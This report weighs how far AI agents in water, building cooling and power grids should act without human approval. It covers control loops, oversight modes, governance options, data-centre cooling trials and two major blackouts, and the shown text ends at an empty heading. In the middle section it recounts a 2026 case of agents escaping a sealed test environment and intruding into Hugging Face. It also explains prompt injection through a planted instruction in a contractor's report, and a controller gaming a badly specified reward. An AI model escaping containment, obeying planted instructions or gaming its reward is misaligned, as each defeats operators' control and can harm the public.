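# Governing AI agents in buildings, power, water and transport before giving them more autonomy

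## AI agents in buildings, power, water and transport, and the dispute over their autonomy

Computers have controlled pumps, circuit breakers, chillers and traffic signals for decades. AI systems now help with some of that work. Often, a program studies a plant's readings and recommends a setting, and an operator decides whether to apply it. The dispute starts when someone proposes letting the program apply the setting without the operator's approval. An owner, regulator or legislature then has to decide what must be in place first.

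An *AI agent* is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, rather than only give advice. Its *autonomy* is the range of actions it may take without a person approving each one. Autonomy in this sense describes what the agent is permitted to do, not how capable it is. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers, valves and signals.

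### From the sensor to the control room

Take a pump that fills a town's water tank. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level the operators want, and sends a command to the pump's motor. The US standards institute NIST, in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology, describes the same loop for every kind of plant: sensor, controller, actuator (the valve, breaker or motor that does the physical work), and back to the sensor. In its simplest form the controller's arithmetic is

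change in pump speed = gain × (set point − measured level).

With a set point of 4.0 metres, a reading of 3.6 metres and a gain of 50 percentage points per metre, the pump runs 20 points faster. The extra speed shrinks as the tank fills. Operators follow this on a screen, where they can also change the set point.

Control loops can nest, with one loop supplying the set point for another, so an AI system can easily be added as an outer loop. To save electricity, it can change the set point to 3.2 metres in the evening and 4.0 metres before breakfast, while the existing controller still runs the motor.

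Engineers usually surround such a loop with protections that work whatever the AI system does. Operating limits are bounds that the AI system cannot change, such as a minimum set point of 3 metres. An independent safety function is a device that brings equipment to a safe state whatever the main controller does, such as a float switch that cuts the pump's power just before the tank overflows. The fallback is the conventional automation or manual operation that takes over when the AI system fails or someone switches it off.

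A whole utility has thousands of these loops, with layers of supervision above them. Engineers commonly describe the layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from 0 at the equipment to 5 in the business offices. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries used the model to sort the uses of AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They merged the top two levels, so the table below has five rows. Its waterworks column is an illustration.

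| Purdue level | At the waterworks | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump motor | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Controller that sets pump speed | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator's screen for one pumping station | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
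| 3: site-wide supervision | Archive of readings from every station | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, purchasing, office systems | Language models and agents for office workflows; analysis of plant and office data together |

The agencies say that predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The list includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show what is actually deployed. Of the uses at the lower levels, only those at level 1 come close to acting on equipment, while the others warn, forecast or recommend. In these terms, giving an AI system more autonomy means letting its output pass back down the levels without a person in between.

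### Three kinds of system, with different faults

"AI" in this debate covers predictive models, learned controllers and language-model agents. A good record with one type is weak evidence about the others.

A predictive model uses past data to estimate something, such as tomorrow's water demand or the chance that a pump's bearing will fail within a month. CISA and its partners note that critical infrastructure has used such statistical and machine-learning methods for many years. The typical fault of a predictive model is a wrong estimate. Its accuracy can drift when the plant changes and no longer resembles the training data, for example after the utility fits a new impeller. False alarms cause needless stoppages and make operators less attentive. But a person or another program has to act on the estimate before it has any physical effect.

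A learned controller issues commands. Developers commonly train one by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program tries actions, often in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total score over time. If the score rewards cheap electricity and a full enough tank but leaves out wear, the controller may learn to switch the pump on and off every few minutes as prices move, ruining the motor while scoring well. The simulator can also misrepresent the real pipes, and real plants produce situations that no training run contained. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that automated systems in such conditions may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

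A language-model agent works from instructions in ordinary language and uses other software as tools. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, updates its memory and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. At the waterworks, it might read the maintenance log, look up the electricity price, run a hydraulic simulation and then lower the set point, though nobody had programmed that sequence.

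This flexibility introduces new faults. The model can hallucinate, meaning it invents a plausible reading or a nonexistent procedure. An attacker can hide an instruction in a contractor's report, and the agent may follow it, a technique called prompt injection. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Al-Refai and colleagues add that errors accumulate from one cycle to the next, that some actions are irreversible, and that in a group of agents, one agent's small mistake becomes another's input.

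An agent can also act outside its assigned task. *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a column in SC Media, describes the 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment, broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face and ran 17,600 actions over about four and a half days. The targets listed in the column are online services, so the case is relevant to whether agents stay within their limits but hardly at all to how they would run a plant.

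### Who approves the pump's new setting

Suppose the AI system calculates that the tank level could be 3.2 metres overnight. With a *human in the loop*, the set point stays at 4.0 metres until an operator approves the change. With a *human on the loop*, the system makes the change itself, while an operator watches and can stop or reverse it. In *unattended operation*, nobody watches routinely, and the town relies on the operating limits, the float switch and the fallback.

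Sharma and Pursiainen match these modes to tasks. They would allow unattended operation for routine work and for actions that are too fast for people, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, provided that built-in safeguards assure safety. They recommend a human on the loop for steady operation and predictive maintenance, and a human in the loop for restoring or reconfiguring a service, where a mistake can do serious harm. For crises, they recommend a *human in command*, who sets goals, limits and escalation thresholds for the whole system. The scheme draws on earlier literature and standards. They expect real systems to switch between modes or run several at once.

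How much a watching operator can do depends on how quickly the harm develops. A slowly draining tank may leave an hour to notice, but a pump that stops abruptly can send a pressure surge down the pipe in seconds, too fast for an override button to help. Requiring human approval is also an imperfect safeguard. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode people's manual skills and their awareness of what the plant is doing. Someone who has approved five hundred sound recommendations will probably read the next one less closely.

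### What "governance first" can mean

People who ask for governance before autonomy may have very different instruments in mind.

A statute binds everyone it covers and takes years to pass. The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts legal duties on AI systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure. With a licence, a regulator permits one operator to carry out a particular activity on stated terms, and can withdraw the permission. If governing agents before giving them more autonomy requires a statute, that may mean waiting for a parliament, whereas a licence requires waiting only until one company has satisfied one regulator.

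Technical standards are more precise than most laws. Sharma and Pursiainen cite two international documents from 2024, one on using non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls and one on how a system returns control to people. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. In the American electricity sector, reliability standards are binding, and power generators must meet them whether or not they use AI, as Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) explains. In that sector, "governance first" could mean new standards or only proof that an AI system meets the existing ones.

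Voluntary guidance can appear quickly, and nobody has to follow it. The nine agencies state that their own document imposes no requirements.

Governance can also mean the operator's own rules, which Ono (2026), in *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI*, divides into three layers. Executives decide what the company will never delegate to an algorithm. Engineers turn those decisions into approval points, stop rules and safe states. Frontline workers get clear authority to override the machine without penalty. A well-run utility could write such rules in weeks, so hardly anyone opposes putting this kind of governance first. The dispute is over the binding forms of governance and who has to be convinced.

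### Three positions

The *rules-first view* holds that binding requirements and proof of safety should come before any increase in autonomy. Its best argument is that greater autonomy may be hard to reverse. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) urge the United States to adopt safeguards now, before AI is so deep in critical infrastructure that fixing problems becomes prohibitively expensive. They note that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in. After five years of automatic set points, for example, the waterworks would no longer have a night operator who could take over.

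Ono, who runs a company in Japan, stresses that nobody can patch a physical failure afterwards the way they can roll back a faulty recommendation on a website. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industry is adopting AI faster than it is learning to monitor its operational networks, and that attackers are already mapping physical control loops. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for such networks. On the rules-first view, the burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who wants to remove the approval step, because the public bears the loss if they are wrong.

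The *operation-first view* holds that AI agents should be allowed to do useful work unless they are shown to cause harm, and that rules should follow experience. Its supporters can argue that waiting harms the public too. More than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage were seeking a connection to the US grid at the end of 2025, and projects that entered operation that year had spent a median of more than five years in the process, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Countries with ageing populations are also running short of people to operate and maintain equipment, and some tasks happen too fast for human approval.

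Supporters can add that reliability duties already apply where AI is deployed, and that the float switch works no matter who chose the set point. If officials write rules before anyone has operating experience, they may guard against the wrong failures. The SC Media columnist makes part of this case, warning against regulation that slows deployment and against rigid checklists that are obsolete "before the ink dries". But the columnist also tells organisations not to deploy autonomous tools without clear controls, visibility and recovery plans.

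*Staged expansion* means raising autonomy step by step, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. The waterworks might let the AI system recommend set points for six months while operators record every disagreement. It could then allow automatic changes of up to 10 centimetres with an operator watching, later a wider range, and finally unattended operation at night. Certain results, agreed in advance, would send the system back a step. This approach is attractive because mistakes come early, when they are small, and the rules can draw on records from the actual plant.

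Parts of this approach are in preparation. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, announced in August a voluntary risk framework that will include autonomy levels, guardrails, tiers of use and templates for the evidence that suppliers and utilities should provide. Al-Refai and colleagues propose something like the graded certification used in aviation and car safety, which requires more evidence as the danger increases. Neither proposal settles whether rules or operating experience should come first. Supporters of rules first will ask who approves each step and whether six calm months of operation can show how an agent would perform in a storm, while their opponents will doubt that a cautious regulator would ever give approval.

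### How much control AI holds in 2026

In the power sector, generating companies use AI for market bids, plant operations, maintenance forecasts and wildfire detection, Mondaq reported in September 2026. The clearest example of language-model agents at work is at the US utility Duke Energy, where agents supplied by Amazon's cloud business prepare data and run parts of the studies that precede a new grid connection. These agents do not control the grid. Amazon says they have cut about two weeks of data preparation to hours. According to T&D World, conventional software runs the physical simulations and engineers make the final decisions. The US energy department is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

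The examples Sharma and Pursiainen gave for water in March 2026 are robots that inspect structures by crawling, flying or swimming through places too dangerous for people. These robots move by themselves, but they only inspect, and conventional controllers and staff still run the treatment process.

Transport has gone furthest in removing human operators. Driverless cars carry passengers, and no remote employee could approve each steering movement in time. The shipping industry is also developing autonomous vessels.

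Buildings lie in between. In some data centres and offices, learned controllers already choose the set points for the cooling plant, and conventional equipment then carries them out, much as in the pump example.

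## Cooling systems in data centres and offices

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Pumps, fans, cooling towers and chillers (refrigeration machines that cool water) carry the heat out of the building. In a typical data centre this equipment uses about 30 to 40% of the energy, as Zhan, Zhu and colleagues report in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Offices, shops and hospitals use much the same equipment to keep people cool.

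### From recommendations to direct control at Google

In 2016, Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use (Evans and Gao, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, 2016). Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommended settings within operating limits. Staff then decided whether to apply each recommendation.

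Evans and Gao report a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. A 15% cut in overhead would lower a hypothetical site's PUE from 1.20 to 1.17. Their published evidence was a graph of one "typical day" of testing, on which PUE fell when staff switched the recommendations on and rose when they switched them off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues criticised the claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

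In August 2018 Google announced that the AI system now applied its own settings. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that data-centre operators prompted the change. They had learned useful practices from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The automatic system runs every five minutes, so a site's staff would have had 288 recommendations a day to consider. The operation-first complaint about human approval was justified here, because the approval step was limiting the benefit.

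Gamble and Gao say that when Google removed that step, it confined the system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% lower than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% lower nine months later. These are Google's own figures, and they are based on a different measure from the 40% figure of 2016. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the algorithm as managing cooling at several data centres "all by itself", but operators still supervised it and could take back control at any time. In the terms used above, Google moved from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, by staged expansion under its own rules.

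### One control cycle

Gamble and Gao only outline the control cycle. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a closely related system more fully in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, which makes building-management systems, and adapted the data-centre method to commercial buildings. Their cycle also runs every five minutes.

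1. The program takes a snapshot of the plant, including temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running. Google's version reads thousands of sensors. Luo and colleagues chose 50 measurements from 176.
2. It lists possible actions. Each action is a combination of twelve settings, such as the chilled-water temperature and the number of pumps running. The program leaves out combinations that break a limit on commands, for instance a chilled-water set point outside roughly 4 to 11 °C, and keeps up to 100,000 of the rest.
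3. Ten neural networks predict what each action would do over the next 15 minutes, both to the plant's energy use and to the readings that have limits. The networks began training from different random values, so the spread of their answers shows how uncertain the prediction is.
4. The program drops every action that might push a reading past its limit. It usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. About 5% of the time it tries a less certain but promising action in order to learn.
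5. The building's own control system checks the chosen action against its own safety rules before passing it to the equipment.
6. If the agent finds no permissible action, or breaks a limit by more than a tolerable amount, the conventional controller takes over.

The test on readings in the fourth step is

predicted reading + spread of the predictions ≤ limit.

Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 7.0 °C. One action has a predicted peak of 6.7 °C with a spread of 0.2, which makes 6.9, so it passes. Another would use less power and has a predicted peak of 6.8 °C, but its spread is 0.4. That makes 7.2, and the program discards it. (All these temperatures are invented.)

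Limits on commands give more reliable protection than limits on readings. The program can guarantee that it never requests a set point outside the permitted range, but not that the water stays below 7 °C, because the weather may change or the forecast may be wrong. In one of the live trials, the agent stayed within its limits on readings most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did.

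The second check, in the building's own system, can catch a corrupted command or a mistake in the agent's copy of the limits. It's much weaker against a faulty sensor that both checks rely on. Luo and colleagues found chillers whose own thermometers read about 1 °C higher than the one on the main supply pipe. The agent learned to set such a chiller about 1 °C above the main pipe's limit, which brought the water in the pipe exactly to the limit and saved energy. If the main pipe's thermometer had been the faulty one, the water could have been too warm and still passed every check.

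People can also end AI control. In these trials, either the developers or Trane could switch the agent off, and the agent could resume only after Trane turned a switch by hand. At Google, the conventional rules take over gradually to avoid a sudden change in the plant.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues tested the agent on a university chiller plant that serves several buildings, and in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months. The agent and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days, so that both operated in similar weather and occupancy. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, then compared the controllers only across hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The agent used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at the university and 13% less at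 the complex.

This is a careful comparison for a working building, and the conventional controller was a strong baseline because engineers had tuned it beforehand. But the developers and their commercial partner were evaluating their own product. They ran the trials between the hot and cold seasons, and the savings shrank in hot weather under heavy load, when the equipment runs near capacity and there is little to optimise. The agent's objective also counted only the chiller plant's energy, so it would exclude any extra energy used by fans elsewhere in the building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

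Much of the effort went into specifying limits. The team and the facility managers eventually set 59 on commands and 24 on readings. The managers had never needed to state them so exactly. Some limits conflicted, leaving the agent with no permissible action. Others stopped it from doing things the conventional controller did routinely, and the team relaxed these.

One limit allowed a chiller to switch on or off no more than once every two hours. Obeying it requires a forecast two hours ahead, while most other actions need a forecast only 5 to 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore used hand-written rules instead of the neural networks to decide how many chillers to run. It also didn't let the agent choose the order in which the chillers start, because the effects of that choice last for weeks.

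The first models had a fault that ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal. The conventional controller had made the same choices so often that a network could predict energy use well from the plant's condition while ignoring the settings, which made it useless for control. The team used engineering knowledge to write tests, such as whether a model predicts higher energy use when two chillers share a load that one could carry. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for releasing a new model.

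These details make it harder to say what "rules first" would require. The limits existed before the agent took control, which fits the rules-first view, but people found the mistakes in them only by running the agent. The agent also retrained every day on new data, so a regulator's approval of one version of the network would have been out of date the next day. A useful approval would have had to cover the limits, the release tests and the fallback.

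### Results from 2025 and 2026

Zhan and colleagues used a learned controller to run the air-cooling units in a working commercial data centre. It learned from the site's past operating records, without trial and error on the live equipment. The team reports cooling-energy savings of 14 to 21% over 2,000 hours of experiments, with no violation of any safety or operating limit. Slower fans are one plausible source of savings this large, because fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan running 10% slower needs about 27% less power. Because safety violations are unacceptable in a working data centre, the team built a test room with 22 servers to compare its controller with other methods.

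Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), at Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, report a smaller saving in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*. They tested control policies on a digital twin, a computer model kept up to date by sensor readings, and had experts verify them. On a real data-centre cooling system, this approach saved up to 4.09% compared with conventional control, within the terms of the service contract. The plant and baseline differ from those of Zhan and colleagues, so the gap between the two results does not measure how much expert checking reduces savings.

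In both cases the developers measured the results themselves. The most independent recent evidence comes from a Las Vegas courthouse, where the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, tested commercial software with a national laboratory. The software used machine learning to predict peak demand and followed fixed rules to adjust the air conditioning. It cut the whole building's energy use by 4.3%, according to GSA's *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026). This smaller percentage isn't necessarily a worse result than in the trials by Luo and colleagues, since a 10% saving on cooling equipment that uses 40% of a building's energy would also cut the building's total use by 4%.

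Early on, courthouse staff had to override the software because weak airflow had made the building muggy. They fixed that fault, but complaints about heat and cold increased during the test, and the maintenance team eventually asked for the software to be disabled. Google's staff, by contrast, had wanted to drop manual approval in 2018 because it slowed them down. GSA concluded that first-generation products of this kind probably need a human in the loop, and that full commissioning could take a year.

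Savings claims for office buildings need particular care. If a researcher lets one room cool down in winter, heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, whose heating then works harder. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated this over five cold days in Indiana. Heating the controlled quarter of a building cost $1.83 less, an apparent saving of 18%. Heating the rest cost $1.21 more, so the building really saved $0.62, or about 1.5%. When energy prices change slowly, the relative error is

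overstatement ÷ true saving = heat flow to neighbouring rooms ÷ heat flow outdoors,

with both flows measured per degree of temperature difference. For a room with no outside walls, the whole apparent saving is fictitious. Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 field studies in commercial buildings, of which 46 did not control the whole building. None of the 46 explicitly accounted for this heat flow when reporting savings.

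Evidence from data centres is also limited. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms, and that performance has degraded in the field as conditions changed. Zhang and colleagues report that the share of surveyed operators who trust AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

### The outside rules that applied

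The requirements in these accounts mostly concern the result, regardless of which controller produces it. Luo and colleagues refer to two standards from the American engineering society ASHRAE, one on thermal comfort and one on ventilation. The building managers set the agent's limits. In the data centre that Zhang and colleagues studied, a service contract constrained the cooling. The courthouse software had to meet GSA's cybersecurity requirements.

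Gamble and Gao, Luo and colleagues, and GSA don't mention any AI-specific approval from an outside regulator. The law may still have required it, since technical reports often leave out permits and insurance terms. In the EU, any such requirement may also depend on whether a building's cooling counts as critical infrastructure under the AI Act.

The industry has started to write its own rules. In February 2026 a working group of the Digital Twin Consortium published ten voluntary "laws" for industrial agents, which van Schalkwyk and Whiteley summarise in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*. In their building example, an agent uses a digital twin to check comfort ranges and building-code compliance before changing a set point. The laws also require human override and a gradual return to simpler control. The consortium's members include suppliers of digital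 twins, which stand to gain if buyers adopt the scheme.

### What a year's delay costs

Whether to wait for stronger rules depends partly on what waiting costs. Take a data centre whose cooling draws 4 MW on average, an agent that saves 10% of that, and electricity at $80 per MWh. All the numbers in this calculation are invented. A year has 8,760 hours, so

4 MW × 8,760 h × 10% × $80 per MWh = $280,320.

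If a year's delay costs $280,320 and an outage costs $10 million, the delay pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of an outage by more than 2.8 percentage points ($280,320 ÷ $10 million). This threshold changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Saving forgone | Reduction in outage risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $280,320 | 2.8 points |
| Agent saves 4%, not 10% | $112,128 | 1.1 points |
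| Staff apply recommendations meanwhile and get half the saving | $140,160 | 1.4 points |
| Delay lasts three months | $70,080 | 0.7 points |
| Outage costs $1 million | $280,320 | 28 points |

At a site that expects one cooling outage in fifty years, the existing risk of an outage is 2% a year. Under the original assumptions, direct control would have to more than double that risk for one year to justify a delay on those grounds alone, which favours the operation-first view. But a review can also find a lasting defect. Removing one that would have added 0.5 percentage points of risk in each of the next ten years would prevent about 5 points in total, easily enough to justify the delay.

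The trials can't show which case is more realistic. By a common statistical rule of thumb, *n* years of operation without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the yearly failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 2.8% would take about 107 years of operation without an outage, summed over all sites. The 2,000 hours that Zhan and colleagues logged are less than a quarter of one year. A company with fifty similar data centres could collect enough data in a little over two years, but an owner with one building can't, and has to judge the agent mainly by its limits, tests and fallback.

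### The same sum for a hospital

Suppose a hospital's cooling draws 1 MW on average, with the same saving and electricity price, so that waiting a year costs $70,080. Suppose also that going ahead now raises the chance of a cooling failure by 0.5 percentage points, and that such a failure would kill one patient on average. By going ahead, the hospital would accept 0.005 expected deaths in return for $70,080, which prices a death at about $14 million. If the added risk were 5 percentage points, the implied price would be $1.4 million.

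Some boards would refuse the trade however large the saving, and with good reason, because the hospital keeps the saving while patients bear the risk and have no say in the decision. Evidence that the added risk is small would also be hard to get, since showing a failure rate below 0.5% a year takes about 600 site-years without a failure.

The closest practical evidence comes from the courthouse, where GSA judged courtrooms unsuitable for the software because of their strict air-conditioning requirements. Operating theatres probably have even stricter ones. The complex in the trials by Luo and colleagues included a clinic, but they report no separate results for it. A hospital could let an agent adjust the air supply to offices and lobbies but not to operating theatres or intensive care. Letting an agent control a shared chiller plant would be riskier because the same chilled water serves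 every room, so the limit on the water's temperature would have to suit the most demanding room.

### How far the success carries over

Water and air change temperature slowly, which gives people time to react when cooling fails. It also allowed Luo and colleagues to choose actions every five minutes and forecast 15 minutes ahead. But if a room's servers give off twice as much heat and nothing else changes, the room will overheat in roughly half the time after a cooling failure. A fault as fast as the pressure surge in the waterworks example leaves no such time to react.

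Google also owned the building, the servers and the AI system, so it would have been the first to suffer from a mistake. That gave it a reason to set cautious limits without being prompted by a regulator. The incentive is weaker where the owner keeps the energy savings while tenants put up with stuffy rooms. Contracts can shift some of the loss back to the owner, but they don't protect people who have no contract with the owner.

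Most cooling commands are easy to reverse, since an operator can restore a set point within minutes, but their effects may last longer. Switching a chiller on and off too often wears it out, and restoring the set point will not recover data lost when servers overheated. Even though most commands are reversible, engineers still had to identify the actions that needed more caution, such as switching chillers, which they restricted with a two-hour limit.

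In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the conventional controller that served as the fallback ran the plant every other day, so any fault in it would have shown up quickly. In a permanent installation, it might sit unused for months while equipment wears, sensors drift and staff lose practice. An owner who wants to rely on it would have to run the plant without the agent from time to time and accept a slightly higher electricity bill on those days.

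None of these deployments tested a language-model agent either. The controllers chose among settings that engineers had listed in advance, so a program could check every command against a limit. An agent that can also edit a maintenance schedule or email a contractor has far more ways to cause harm, and limits on the chilled water would block very few of them.

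## Electricity grids

An electricity grid stores very little energy, so generators and batteries have to supply what customers are using at that moment. Any mismatch changes the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When customers draw more power than the turbines receive from steam, water or gas, the turbines slow down and the frequency falls. The frequency can reach a dangerous level in seconds, whereas cooling water takes minutes to warm up.

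Just after a large power station fails, before anything else responds, the frequency falls at roughly this rate:

fall in Hz per second = normal frequency × missing power ÷ (2 × *H* × capacity of the running machines).

Here *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. If a hypothetical European grid with 30 GW of running machines and an *H* of 4 seconds loses 1.5 GW of generation, its frequency falls by 50 × 1.5 ÷ (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.31 Hz per second. At that rate, it would take a little over three seconds to drop from 50 to 49 Hz, the frequency at which European grids start cutting off customers automatically.

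### Where a person has time to approve

| Time available | What responds | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Protective relays detect a fault and open circuit breakers | Choose the relay's settings in advance |
| Seconds | Generators and batteries adjust their output; relays cut off some customers if frequency falls too far | Choose the settings in advance |
| Several seconds to minutes | Control software sends generators new targets every few seconds | Watch, and suspend the software |
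| Minutes to half an hour | Operators redispatch generators (change their output), switch lines or order local cuts | Approve each action |
| Hours to years | Planners schedule maintenance, reserves and new lines | Study, discuss and revise |

In the top two rows, humans cannot physically approve each action, so engineers approve the rule long before the relay applies it. Grids have therefore never had a human in the loop for every action, and no serious version of the rules-first view could require one.

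A few minutes can be enough time for people to prevent a grid collapse. In February 2021, the Texas grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes, and generators could have begun disconnecting after nine minutes. Operators prevented a collapse by ordering deep cuts in demand.

The same distinction applies to AI. An engineer has time to test relay settings that an agent proposes for tomorrow, but not to check the decisions of an agent that replaces the relay.

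More of the grid's problems now fall at the fast end of the table. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces reliability standards for the transmission grid and large generators. In May it issued its most serious level of alert about data centres and other computing loads. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports events in which more than 1,000 MW of such load dropped off the grid within seconds, which is comparable to losing a large generator. The actions that NERC (2026) calls essential cover the modelling, monitoring, protection and control of these loads. They concern AI as a customer of the grid and do not address the use of AI to operate it.

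### August 2003: an alarm system that failed silently

When a power line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to other lines. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, share a load of 210 MW, or 70 MW each. If one disconnects, the other two must carry 105 MW each, and if they disconnect too, the overload spreads to lines farther away. Engineers call this a *cascading failure*. Operators guard against it by keeping enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any single element, a rule known as N-1. In the example, N-1 limits the total load to 200 MW.

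On 14 August 2003, a cascading failure cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), by the two governments' joint task force, reconstructs what happened. At 14:14, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The screens did not show the failure, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines, all carrying less than their rated load, sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had not cut back, and tripped.

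People elsewhere noticed problems and phoned FirstEnergy, but its operators didn't put the reports together. The regional coordinator should have provided a second view of the grid, but it couldn't because an engineer there had switched off the automatic runs of its grid-analysis program to fix a data problem and forgotten to switch them on again. At 16:06 another major line tripped, and within about seven minutes the cascade had spread across the north-east.

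The task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had most of two hours, ample time for a human to approve the cut, but they did not know it was needed.

An AI adviser might have noticed that the telephone calls contradicted the quiet alarm screen. A much simpler device might also have detected the failure, such as a timer that sounds when the alarm program stops sending a regular signal. An AI adviser that relied on the failed alarm program would have been as misinformed as the operators.

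### April 2025: a collapse within half a minute

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with a problem with voltage, which grid operators must also keep within limits. Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

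ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened an expert panel to investigate. The panel's final report (2026) attributes the collapse to several interacting factors, including oscillations, weaknesses in voltage control and the disconnection of generators. Power and voltage had been swinging for half an hour before the collapse. Operators reduced exports to France and reconnected lines, which calmed the swings but also raised voltages.

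Many solar and wind plants were running at a fixed ratio of reactive to ordinary power, so when they reduced their output they also absorbed less reactive power. The Spanish government's inquiry found that some conventional power stations had absorbed less than the rules required. Shortly before 12:33, generators began to disconnect. When a generator that had been absorbing reactive power disconnected, the voltage rose, which caused more to disconnect. The peninsula's grid collapsed in less than half a minute. Automatic protection cut off customers as the frequency fell, but that could not stop the collapse, and removing load tends to raise voltage further.

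No AI agent caused either blackout. Both involved human mistakes and errors in automated systems, though in different ways. In Ohio, people had time to act but lacked the information. In Spain, operators saw the oscillations and acted on them, but once the generators started to disconnect, only equipment already set up correctly could have helped.

The two events therefore support different uses of AI. In 2003, a program that checked whether the control room's information matched the actual state of the grid could have helped without any authority over equipment. In 2025, a program could have simulated the side effects of each measure while operators still had minutes to choose. Giving a program direct control in the last thirty seconds would have been far riskier, because nobody had useful operating data for the state the grid was in by then.

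### The grid as a competition

The best-known public test of AI on this problem is *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE has organised with research partners since 2019. An agent runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps. At each step it sees the flows on the lines and can switch lines on or off, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change generators' output. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and the run ends if the agent can no longer supply the customers.

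In the 2020 edition, an agent that did nothing scored 0. To score 100, an agent had to get through every test week without a blackout and cut operating costs. One track added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning, and another varied the share of renewable power. The winning team, from Baidu, scored about 59 on the first track and about 25 on the second. Learned agents found useful switching actions, including combinations that a human dispatcher would rarely try, but they still failed in scenarios that a real grid would have to survive.

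Later editions came closer to real grid operation. In 2021 agents also had to warn a human operator before they ran into problems, with a limit on alarms so that they couldn't warn constantly. In 2022 the organisers enlarged the grid to 118 substations, compared with more than 2,000 in RTE's own grid.

The simulator probably differs from a real grid more in its timing and data than in its size. It calculates a settled state for each five-minute step, so the entire collapse in Spain and Portugal would fit inside one step and never appear. It also gives agents complete and accurate readings, which FirstEnergy's operators did not have. A high score is evidence that an agent can find good switching actions for a dispatcher to consider, but it is little evidence that the agent can handle a sudden disturbance or a failed sensor.

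### Language-model agents on simulated grids

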